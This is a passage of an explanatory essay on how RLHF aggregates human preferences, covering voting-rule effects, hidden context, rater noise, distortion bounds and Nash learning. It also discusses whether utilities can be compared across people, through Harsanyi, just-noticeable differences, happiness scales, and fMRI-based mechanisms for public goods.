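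Because the Borda count breaks Arrow's third condition, the result depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. A developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70%. B now has the highest score, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

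Chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. But the weights depend on how the developer chooses to measure the similarity between two answers.

Some developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. This rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

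### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. It asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the richer students a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college.

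The student's income is the hidden context here. The reward model's input includes only questions and answers, so it must give each answer a single score for everyone. If people's choices contain no noise, each person adds to an answer's Borda count only the share of other answers she ranks below it. A poorer student can rank the grant first, but she can't show that it matters far more to her than the other options.

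Hidden context can arise without differences between people, for example when comparisons use different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged which answer was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

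| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because harmful answers to jailbreaks often look helpful. The model in the last row gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and the range is wide where the picks conflict. The cautious version uses a score near the bottom of each answer's range. This nearly halved the failures, even though the training included no information that the data mixed two questions.

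These figures describe reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot. Caution also suits this case particularly well, because a chatbot should usually avoid a harmful answer even when it is helpful. When a small group strongly objects to something that most people need, the same caution could let that group decide the outcome.

### Why noise in people's answers helps

Suppose a chatbot's users belong to two groups. For 60% of them, answer A has a utility of 0.5 and answer B a utility of 0.6. For the other 40%, A has a utility of 1 and B has none. If a given utility means the same for everyone, the averages are

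- A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70
- B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36

so A is much better on average. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, however, B wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model will score it higher.

Real people sometimes pick the answer they like less. In the Bradley–Terry model, a multiplier β sets how often this happens:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(u(x) − u(y)))).

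A high β means that people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. With β = 5, members of the larger group pick B only 62% of the time, because the two answers are almost equally good for them. Members of the smaller group almost never pick B, so it wins about 38% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores A higher. With β = 50, the larger group picks B 99% of the time, so B wins about 60% of all comparisons and the reward model wrongly scores it higher. The switch from A to B happens when β is about 16.

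To see what the noise adds, suppose A is worth only 0.1 to the smaller group instead of 1. B is now slightly better on average.

| Value of A to the smaller group | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | B's wins at β = 5 | B's wins at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 38% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 52% | 60% |

A learner can tell the two cases apart and choose correctly in both when people's picks are noisy, but nearly noiseless picks look the same in both cases, so no method of training on them can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if picks depend only on which option a person prefers, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, however much data it has.

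Noise helps only up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, imagine an option that is worth 1 more than the alternative to 70% of people and much less than the alternative to the other 30%. With β = 1, the majority picks the option 73% of the time, which gives it 51% of all picks even if the minority never picks it. The option therefore wins no matter how much the minority suffers from it.

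### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad such losses can get. They measure a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person picks according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. When β is 50 in the example above, choosing B gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, but the ratio can be larger for other populations.

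Some loss is unavoidable. If each person contributes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. The proof describes a population in which every comparison comes out even. With β = 5, such a population could look like this:

1. One special answer is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest.
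2. Each of the many other answers is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the first group.
3. Against any other answer, the special one gets almost all the picks of the 20% and about 38% of the picks of the 80%. That adds up to 50%.
4. The other answers also split 50–50 against each other.

The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others each have 0.08, but no amount of this kind of data shows which answer is special. A method can only guess, and with many answers it will almost always choose one whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.5.

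The loss occurs because the S-shaped curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 moves someone's chance of picking an answer 12 percentage points away from 50%. A gap ten times as large moves it only 49 points, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

The value of β for real people is an empirical question. Gölz and colleagues suggest that someone might choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, which gives a β of about 4.6 and an unavoidable distortion of about 2.34. They call this quite reasonable for a worst case, but some population could still get less than half of the achievable benefit.

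RLHF does worse than the unavoidable minimum:

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Required to stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

These figures are approximations for large β. At β = 4.6, the exact upper limit for unconstrained RLHF is about 5.5.

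The same analysis applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. They also prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large under some uneven ways of choosing which models to pair. Chatbot Arena itself chooses unevenly, showing new and highly ranked models more often.

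### Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF has to put all answers on a single scale, even when most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback drops the scale and treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each one's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

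For the family's holiday, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. Any fixed choice would lose to one of the others by two votes to one. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, Nash learning always picks it. The result therefore does not depend on how many others each option beats, and exact copies in the pool do not change it. Near-copies still can, according to Halpern and colleagues.

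The guarantee of about β/2 follows from the definition of the game. The trained model wins at least half its comparisons against every other model, including the one with the highest average utility. If that model gave people far more utility on average, it would beat the trained model more than half the time, even if the S-shaped curve shrank the effect of strong preferences as much as it can. The maximum shrinkage therefore limits the gap in average utility between the two models.

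Nash learning still follows majorities. In the example with two groups of users and β = 50, B beats A 60–40, so Nash learning picks B just as RLHF does. Its advantage is that it limits how bad the outcome can be without requiring information about how strongly people feel. A developer might also dislike the randomness, since someone who asks the same question twice could get conflicting answers on a divisive topic.

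### Why staying near the original model makes RLHF worse

In practice, developers penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, because a model optimised too strongly for reward can begin to write nonsense. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Gölz and colleagues prove that this penalty can greatly increase the distortion of RLHF.

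Their proof uses three answers. The following numbers fit it for β = 10:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 people in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Answer c is by far the best, and a is about 500 times better than b on average. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve c, so raters hardly ever compare a with b. Both lose to c almost every time, but the two enthusiasts in every 10,000 nearly always pick b over c. As a result, b wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons against c, while a wins about 2.2, so the reward model scores b slightly above a.

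This mistake does no harm if the language model can learn to write c. But suppose the original model almost never writes c and writes a and b about equally often. The penalty then stops the trained model from moving to c but leaves it free to move between a and b. It moves to b and loses nearly all the utility it could have had. Nash learning avoids this because its opponent has to stay near the original model too, so the contest is mostly between a and b, and most people prefer a.

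The example depends on raters comparing answers very different from those the language model usually writes. Many developers instead collect comparisons of the model's own answers. For that case, Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be, only that its distortion is at least about β when β is large.

### Losses outside the worst case

A worst-case bound does not show how much users typically lose. Measuring that loss would require people's true utilities, which their choices do not reveal. Aouad and colleagues instead simulated people with 200 digital twins, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these probabilities, they worked out a utility function for each twin, then averaged the functions.

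A standard reward model trained on simulated choices ranked the two answers in the opposite order from their average utility in 12–13% of pairs. The sign estimator, the paper's own method, cut this to about 8%. These percentages count every reversal equally, so they don't measure how much utility the twins lost. The loss could be tiny if most reversals were between nearly equal answers.

Digital twins may also understate how much people disagree. Pew Research Center found that its twins made members of a group seem more alike than they are. If the twins that Aouad and colleagues used do the same, standard training would probably do worse with real people. When the researchers made their twins' preferences more varied, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

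The sign estimator changes one part of reward-model training. Standard training fits the model to the percentage of people who pick each answer. The sign estimator instead judges the model only by how often the answer it scores higher is the one that people pick. Aouad and colleagues show that the standard approach gives a person's utilities less weight the more certain her picks are, at least when the differences between answers follow a bell curve. Someone who feels strongly, and so would almost always choose the same way, has less influence than her feelings justify.

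They prove that, with enough data, the sign estimator ranks answers by average utility if people's preferences are symmetrical around the average. Roughly, for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else must like it less by the same amount. The 60–40 example breaks this condition because the larger group cares slightly about the choice and the smaller group cares a lot. With β = 50, the sign estimator too would pick B. The twins' preferences were not symmetrical either, so the sign estimator's success with them is encouraging. But the worst violations of the condition occur in cases like the Pell Grant, where a minority needs something that most people do not.

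### Using what answers have in common

Another way to reduce the loss is to assume that preferences have some structure. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, describe every option by the same d attributes. For films, these might be humour, action and romance. Each voter gives the attributes different weights, and an option's utility is the weighted sum:

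u(option) = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + w_d·a_d.

If a voter's weights are 0.7 for humour, 0.2 for action and 0.1 for romance, a film that is half humour and half action has a utility of 0.45 for her. Each voter's weights add up to 1, as do each option's attributes.

Ge and colleagues assume that people report their rankings without noise, which is normally the hardest case. Without the shared attributes, the guarantees get worse as the number of options grows, and a chatbot has practically unlimited possible answers. With the shared attributes, the guarantee depends only on d. The best rule that uses chance has a distortion of at most 2√d, and no rule can do better than a fixed multiple of √d. For rules that do not use chance, distortion grows at least as fast as d².

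With 100 attributes, the limit of 2√d is 20, which is a weak guarantee. Aouad and colleagues used 2,880 attributes for each chatbot answer, which would give a limit of 107. Ge and colleagues therefore also show how to compute the safest choice for a particular set of votes, which is the option, or mix of options, with the lowest distortion across all the utilities that could have produced those votes.

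They tested it on film ratings and on 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. As expected, it gave better guarantees than the standard voting rules. The guarantees also improved as they used more attributes, although the general theory predicts the opposite. The guarantees are limits on how badly a choice could turn out for the voters, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

A developer could also ask each person for more information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, since both produce a 50–50 result. Two comparisons per person are enough to separate such groups if their preferences have a suitable structure and the developer records which picks came from the same person. Whitfill and Slocum's method of asking how much each improvement is worth also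 adds information about the strength of preferences, but it has the problems that come with stated amounts.

If developers knew the groups, they could aim for something other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them ranks the first higher, because for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group and let users choose between the results. This avoids a single compromise but may mean that people mostly hear what they already believe.

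### Who is asked

An aggregation rule can count only the people whose answers are collected. In the 60–40 example with β = 50, B wins because 60% of users slightly prefer it. If the developer happened to recruit only 45% of the raters from that group, A would win, even with the same users and training method.

Raters are usually a small, unrepresentative sample of the people a system will affect. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their GPT-3 training. The college chatbot's feedback comes from its customers, so it leaves out students who could not afford the service, and those students probably need the Pell Grant most.

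Pollsters correct for uneven samples by weighting responses. If poorer students make up 20% of raters but 50% of applicants, a developer could count each of their picks 2.5 times and each of the other picks 0.625 times. This works only if the developer recorded which raters were poorer, and standard reward-model training discards that information. Weighting also makes the results depend heavily on a few people when a group is small, and it can't represent a group with no raters. Even with perfect weighting, the Borda count would not measure how much the grant matters to those who need it.

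Some projects have recruited more widely. For the 2024 dataset PRISM, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries and recorded who gave which answer. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. A broader sample makes it easier to see where groups disagree, but someone still has to decide which population the sample should represent.

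For the college chatbot, that population could be its customers, everyone who applies to college, or everyone whose taxes pay for the grants. These groups would probably disagree about what the chatbot should mention. The developer can't choose a group by asking people which one should count, because she would first have to decide whom to ask.

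## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Suppose the developer has settled whom to ask and can measure each person's utility without error. She still can't add up the measurements until she has put them on one scale. Say an assistant must choose between plans A and B for two people, Ann and Ben:

| | Ann's utility for A and B | Ben's utility for A and B | Total for A | Total for B |
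|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann's numbers tripled | 3 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both people scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person's choices determine their utilities except for the unit and the zero point, so all three rows describe the same two people making the same choices. But plan B has the higher total at first, plan A does after we triple Ann's numbers, and the plans tie when we rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

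Only the units cause this problem. If we added 10 to both of Ann's numbers, both totals would rise by 10 and the better plan would stay the same. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of a spare concert ticket in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. We can decide which friend should have it by comparing how much each would gain from going, without knowing who is happier to begin with. We do need to know who is worse off to apply a rule that helps the worst-off person, like the one the philosopher John Rawls proposed. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them removes the problem of units, since tripling Ann's numbers triples both products. But the result then depends on where each person's zero lies.

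### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add utilities at all? Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known answer. His theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's choices between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
2. The ranking that the assistant uses for the whole group meets them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assistant.

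The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + constant.

If the assistant also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, the weights are positive.

In outline, the proof starts from condition 3, which implies that W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and by condition 2 the same is true for the group. Other odds give the correspondingly weighted average. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, because no other function behaves this way.

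This rules out maximising the product of people's utilities, or the utility of the worst-off. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, then under a weighted sum, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to one of them outright, although the coin toss seems fairer. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to give up condition 2.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Weights of 1 and 1 on the original numbers give the same W as weights of ⅓ and 1 after Ann's numbers are tripled. The theorem also allows someone who favours plan A to give Ann a weight of 3 from the start. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify training a chatbot on the average utility of its users. His theorem supports using some weighted sum, but an unweighted average also needs a common unit.

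### Robbins and the view from someone else's position

The economist Lionel Robbins thought that science could not compare one person's utility with another's. In 1938 he retold a story about a high-caste Brahmin who rejected Bentham's arithmetic because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he knew of no observation that would prove the man wrong. He thought people made such comparisons as value judgements and should not present them as findings of economics. He did not call them meaningless, as a commentary in Mises Wire points out.

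Harsanyi replied that we make these comparisons by imagining ourselves in other people's positions. He wrote a person's utility as

uᵢ = V(position, psychological make-up).

The position covers the resources a person has, and the make-up covers whatever in her genes, education and experience explains her tastes. V stands for the laws of psychology, which are the same for everyone. To judge how much Ben would enjoy the concert, Ann should therefore imagine hearing it with his ears and upbringing. Her judgements will sometimes be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi admits that we may be unable to settle some cases. If a group claims to get great pleasure from an obscure kind of abstract art that leaves us cold, we may never find out whether its members are deceiving themselves.

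This is a good answer to a sceptic who doubts that a stranger's broken leg hurts more than our own stubbed toe, but it doesn't derive the units of utility from people's choices. A version of V that tripled the utility of everyone born in Leeds would predict exactly the same choices as the original. We would reject it because people from Leeds have much the same bodies and brains as everyone else, and similar causes usually have similar effects. That reason is sensible, but it comes from biology rather than choices, and it gets weaker as people become less alike.

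In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes how fully two people's preferences are satisfied from how well off they are. Someone who has learned to want very little may have nearly everything she wants and still be badly off.

### Equal range and equal variance

Scaling everyone from 0 to 1, as Hibbard does, assumes that the step from the worst outcome to the best is equally large for each person. Health economists similarly set death at 0 and full health at 1. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same back pain, and a treatment would either cure it or kill them. Ann would accept the treatment only if it worked at least 95% of the time, and Ben would accept it at 70%. On this scale, curing Ann adds 0.05 and curing Ben adds 0.30, so a clinic that could cure only one would choose Ben. But the pain may be just as bad for both, and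 Ann may simply be more afraid of dying. Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both objected that such utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which they thought had no moral significance, though Harsanyi disagreed.

The 0-to-1 scale also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If we add a plan C, which Ann rates at −4 and Ben at 1, neither would choose it. But Ann's scale now has to run from −4 to 1, so her preference for A over B shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and B wins by 1.8 to 1.

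If the list contained only the college chatbot's possible answers, the richer student's mild interest in essay tips would count as much as the poorer student's need for a Pell Grant. If it covered whole lives, the grant would take up a much larger share of the poorer student's range than the tips would of the richer student's. That seems closer to the truth, but people would have to judge the best and worst lives imaginable, which nobody has lived.

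Another option is to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labellers' amounts. This assumes that the options as a whole matter equally to everyone, while a 0-to-1 scale assumes this only of the gap between the best and worst options. Suppose a town has ten possible sites for a rubbish dump. Ann objects to one site and Ben objects equally to five. On a 0-to-1 scale, each objection counts as 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes Ann's objection count as 3.3 and each of Ben's as 2, because Ann's concern is concentrated on one site. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020 as a way of giving everyone an equal say. That is attractive in a vote, but the method is a poor measure of need. It treats Ann and Ben as having the same amount at stake even if Ann objects because the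 fumes would put her in hospital and Ben objects because the dump would spoil his view.

### Money

Willingness to pay measures everyone's preferences in dollars, but it can give richer people's preferences more weight. Suppose that giving up 1% of their wealth hurts everyone equally. Ann has $20,000 and would pay $200 for plan A. Ben has $2 million and would pay $20,000 for plan B. The plans matter equally to them, but measured in dollars, Ben's preference counts a hundred times as much as Ann's.

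We could correct for this by counting each of Ann's dollars a hundred times, but choosing that number requires assuming how much a dollar matters to each of them, which is the comparison we wanted to use money to make. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend would remove the effect of wealth but bring back the assumption that everyone has an equal stake in the options.

### Just-noticeable differences

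Edgeworth, who imagined the hedonimeter, also proposed a unit for it. He wrote in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived this idea from axioms in 1975, and *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derived it from different axioms.

They start from the fact that people can't detect very small differences. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. A person therefore prefers x to y only if

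u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is her just-noticeable difference, which psychologists usually define as the smallest difference she detects 75% of the time. If we triple Ann's utilities, her δ triples too, so the number of noticeable steps between two plans doesn't change. Suppose Ann's δ is 0.25 and Ben's is 1. Plan A is four steps better for Ann, and plan B is two steps better for Ben, so A wins in whatever units we write their utilities.

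Argenziano and Gilboa's main axiom covers changes that affect only one person. Society should prefer such a change if, and only if, that person does. If she can't tell the difference, society shouldn't care about it either. They prove that, for outcomes a whole number of steps apart, social utility is then

u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)·u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)·u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)·uₙ,

where δ₀ is the smallest difference that matters to society and c is a constant. One step for Ann and one step for Ben are both exactly at society's threshold, so they count equally. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this one gives the weights, and people with finer discrimination get more.

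Under Ng's axiom, society should approve a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody notices being worse off. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would allow someone to take money from another person in amounts too small to notice. Their own axiom does not apply to such transfers, because they affect more than one person.

The method gives sensible answers in some familiar cases. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, while other drivers may not. Someone with nothing notices the first dollar of daily spending, while someone who already spends $500 a day probably won't notice one more. But the method also gives a fine wine to a connoisseur and a cheap one to someone who can't tell them apart, which seems unfair if the connoisseur developed his palate by being rich. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could learn to appreciate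 wine. Sharing the good bottles may therefore produce more noticeable steps in total over several years.

That reply doesn't address the difference between noticing a change and caring about it. An interior designer might reliably prefer each of fifty shades of white paint to the next. A patient might distinguish only three levels of pain: none, bearable and unbearable. Counting steps makes the best paint 49 steps better than the worst, but makes having no pain only two steps better than unbearable pain.

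Research on RLHF often relies on Edgeworth's assumption without mentioning him. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, as do Gölz and colleagues in their work on distortion. Under that assumption, the Bradley–Terry model gives everyone the same just-noticeable difference of about 1.1 points, the lead at which a person picks the better answer 75% of the time. Suppose two raters care equally about an answer, but one works carefully and picks it 95% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 73% of the time. The model would assign the answer a lead of about 3 points for the careful rater and 1 for the distracted one, so the careful rater's preference would count about three times as much in the average.

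### Brain activity in physical units

Brain measurements have physical units, but they still require these choices. The same nerve activity can produce different fMRI signals in people of different ages, or in one person before and after coffee. Electrodes that counted nerve impulses directly would solve that problem. But if Ann's cells fired 40 times a second for plan A and Ben's fired 20 times a second for plan B, we could conclude that Ann cared twice as much only by assuming that an impulse stands for the same amount of value in both brains.

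The brain may also rescale its signals, as it seemed to do when participants in a study by Cross and colleagues valued snacks. If this holds for larger decisions, a billionaire choosing between yachts and a refugee choosing between shelters could show equally strong signals. Adding those signals would resemble the equal-range and equal-variance methods, with each person's brain determining which options set the scale.

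### The dispute over happiness scales

Governments already compare people's happiness by asking them to rate it. According to the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve well-being, this requires that equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in feeling and that each number mean the same thing to everyone. Economists disagree about whether either condition holds.

Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, a draft of a paper published in 2019, attack the assumption about equal steps. They compare two imaginary groups:

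| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, and we put the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1, group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, while group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. But the answers tell us only who is happier than whom, so we may stretch the scale in any way that keeps people in the same order. One such change replaces each person's happiness X with −exp(−cX), which makes gaps between unhappy people larger than gaps between happy ones. The mean becomes

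−exp(−c·mean + ½·c²·variance).

With c = 2, group A scores about −0.74 and group B about −0.76, so group A is now happier. Group A comes out ahead because group B's wider spread leaves its unhappiest members worse off than group A's. Bond and Lang prove that a rescaling can always reverse the ranking of two groups with bell-shaped distributions unless their spreads are exactly equal. The argument applies to any rating with a few ordered categories, which would include star ratings of chatbot answers.

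In an empirical appendix of the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known findings. They ranked 59 countries by average happiness, then skewed the happiness distribution in one direction or the other, about as much as American wealth is skewed.

| Country | Rank if gaps at the top are larger | Rank with a bell curve | Rank if gaps at the bottom are larger |
|---|---|---|---|
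| Nigeria | 1 | 5 | 59 |
| Ghana | 2 | 7 | 57 |
| Mexico | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Sweden | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| Qatar | 15 | 8 | 1 |

The correlation between the two lopsided rankings was only 0.19. The shape of the curve also changed the trade-off between unemployment and inflation in Europe. With a bell curve, one percentage point of unemployment reduced happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. When the top of the curve was stretched slightly, one point of unemployment was as bad as one point of inflation.

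The size of the problem depends on how far people's use of the scale departs from equal steps. Anthony Lepinteur and a co-author found in experiments that the departures were mild, and re-estimated results from more than 80 papers to see how such departures would change them. The effects nearly always kept the same direction, but not the same relative sizes. In one version of their paper they call statistical significance largely robust, and in another they call statistical inference unreliable. The findings are more reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy than for a system that has to decide how much inflation to accept to reduce unemployment.

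Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend numerical ratings of feelings by showing that they predict behaviour. They used roughly 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status. The margin was narrow for moving house in Germany, where the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 8.9%. It was wider for changing jobs in Britain, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

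The chance of leaving also fell in a fairly straight line as satisfaction rose. This makes Bond and Lang's most extreme rescalings less plausible, although it shows that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in feeling only if the urge to leave grows in proportion to unhappiness. The study provides much less evidence about comparisons between people, because its main models compare each person with herself over time, removing her usual level of satisfaction. They show that Ann is more likely to quit when her rating falls from 7 to 5, but not that her 7 means the same as Ben's.

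Wherever the data allowed, Bond and Lang tested the assumption that different groups use the same cut-offs for their answers, and they rejected it every time. Their test also assumes that the distribution is a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so they could have got this result because the shape was wrong. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in scale use more directly. They gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone, and found substantial differences that were related to demographics. To correct for these differences, they estimate where each person centres her answers and how widely she spreads them.

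The flatmates with the bedroom window show how this could help. She rated having it open at 9, and he rated having it shut at 6. Suppose we ask both to rate two grey squares whose darkness is 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale. He answers 2 and 8, but she answers 8 and 9.5. Her answers fit

rating = 7.5 + 0.25 × true value,

so her 9 for the window corresponds to a true value of 6, the same as his. The correction works here only if she rates feelings in the same way as she rates squares. It also can't show whether a 6 matters as much in her life as it does in his, because a square has a darkness we can check and a wish for fresh air doesn't.

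### Preferences about other people's lives

Armstrong points out that even if we had a perfect common scale, weighting everyone's preferences by intensity and adding them up would be a problem, because many of our preferences concern what other people do or experience. Suppose one woman in a village of 1,000 wants to practise a minority religion, and this is worth 50 to her. Each of the other 999 would slightly prefer that she didn't, by 0.1. The total against her is 99.9, so a system that maximised the sum would stop her, even though her practising the religion wouldn't much affect anyone else's life.

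Armstrong considers leaving out all preferences about other people. That would protect the woman, but it would also remove most of what people want for their society, including the wish that strangers should have basic rights. A narrower rule would leave out only preferences for others to suffer or do badly. Harsanyi similarly wanted to exclude sadism, envy and malice from the sum. Armstrong would still allow for punishment that deters crime or gives a victim redress.

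The narrower rule is hard to apply. A man who wants to be the best-paid person in his office may make exactly the same choices as one who wants his colleagues to earn less than he does, but the rule counts the first man's ambition and discards the second man's spite. The rule might not protect the woman either, since her neighbours may sincerely believe her religion will harm her. Armstrong still thinks people might agree to something like it if they bargained, because most care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's. Most of the villagers probably do something their neighbours mildly dislike, and would give up a 0.1 objection to someone else's religion to be left alone themselves.

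## What happens when brain measures and reports are used together?

A designer can both scan people and ask them what they value. She could use the scan to discourage people from lying about their preferences, or to check whether the values they state show up in their brains. In one experiment, a scan that was barely better than guessing was enough to get almost everyone to tell the truth. In another, brain activity tracked how much people valued snacks but not how much they said they would pay for environmental policies.

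### The free-rider problem

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it, such as clean air or a shared garden. Suppose five neighbours are considering a $25 garden that is worth either $9 or $1 to each of them. If the group charges people in proportion to the values they report, someone who values the garden at $9 has a reason to say $1. Saying $1 will usually not change whether the group buys the garden, but it will reduce her bill. If the group splits the cost equally instead, anyone who values the garden at $1 has to pay $5.

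Economists would like a rule that does four things:

1. It buys the good exactly when its total value to the group is greater than its cost.
2. It makes honesty each person's best policy, whatever the others do.
3. It collects exactly enough money to cover the cost.
4. It leaves nobody worse off on average for taking part.

The economists Green and Laffont showed in 1977 that no rule can do all four if it has only people's reports to go on. These rules can move money between people, unlike the voting rules in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that isn't enough. The five neighbours show why:

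1. Suppose four of them value the garden at $9 and one values it at $1. The total is $37, so the group should buy it and has to collect $25.
2. If one of the four claimed to value it at only $1, the reported total would still be $29, so the group would still buy it.
3. The rule cannot charge her more than $1 after that claim, because someone who really valued the garden at $1 would then be worse off.
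4. Honesty is her best policy only if it costs her no more than lying, so she can't pay more than $1 when she tells the truth either.
5. The same is true of the other three, and the fifth neighbour also pays at most $1. The group collects at most $5.

### A tax for disagreeing with the scanner

The proof assumes that the group knows only what people report. Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, added a second source of information, a guess at each person's value based on an fMRI scan. Each round went as follows:

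1. A participant in the scanner saw what an abstract good was worth to her in that round. The value was either low ($0–2) or high ($8–10).
2. She saw the size of her group, which ranged from 5 to 25 people, and the cost of the good, which was $5 per person.
3. She had three seconds to report "high" or "low", and was free to lie.
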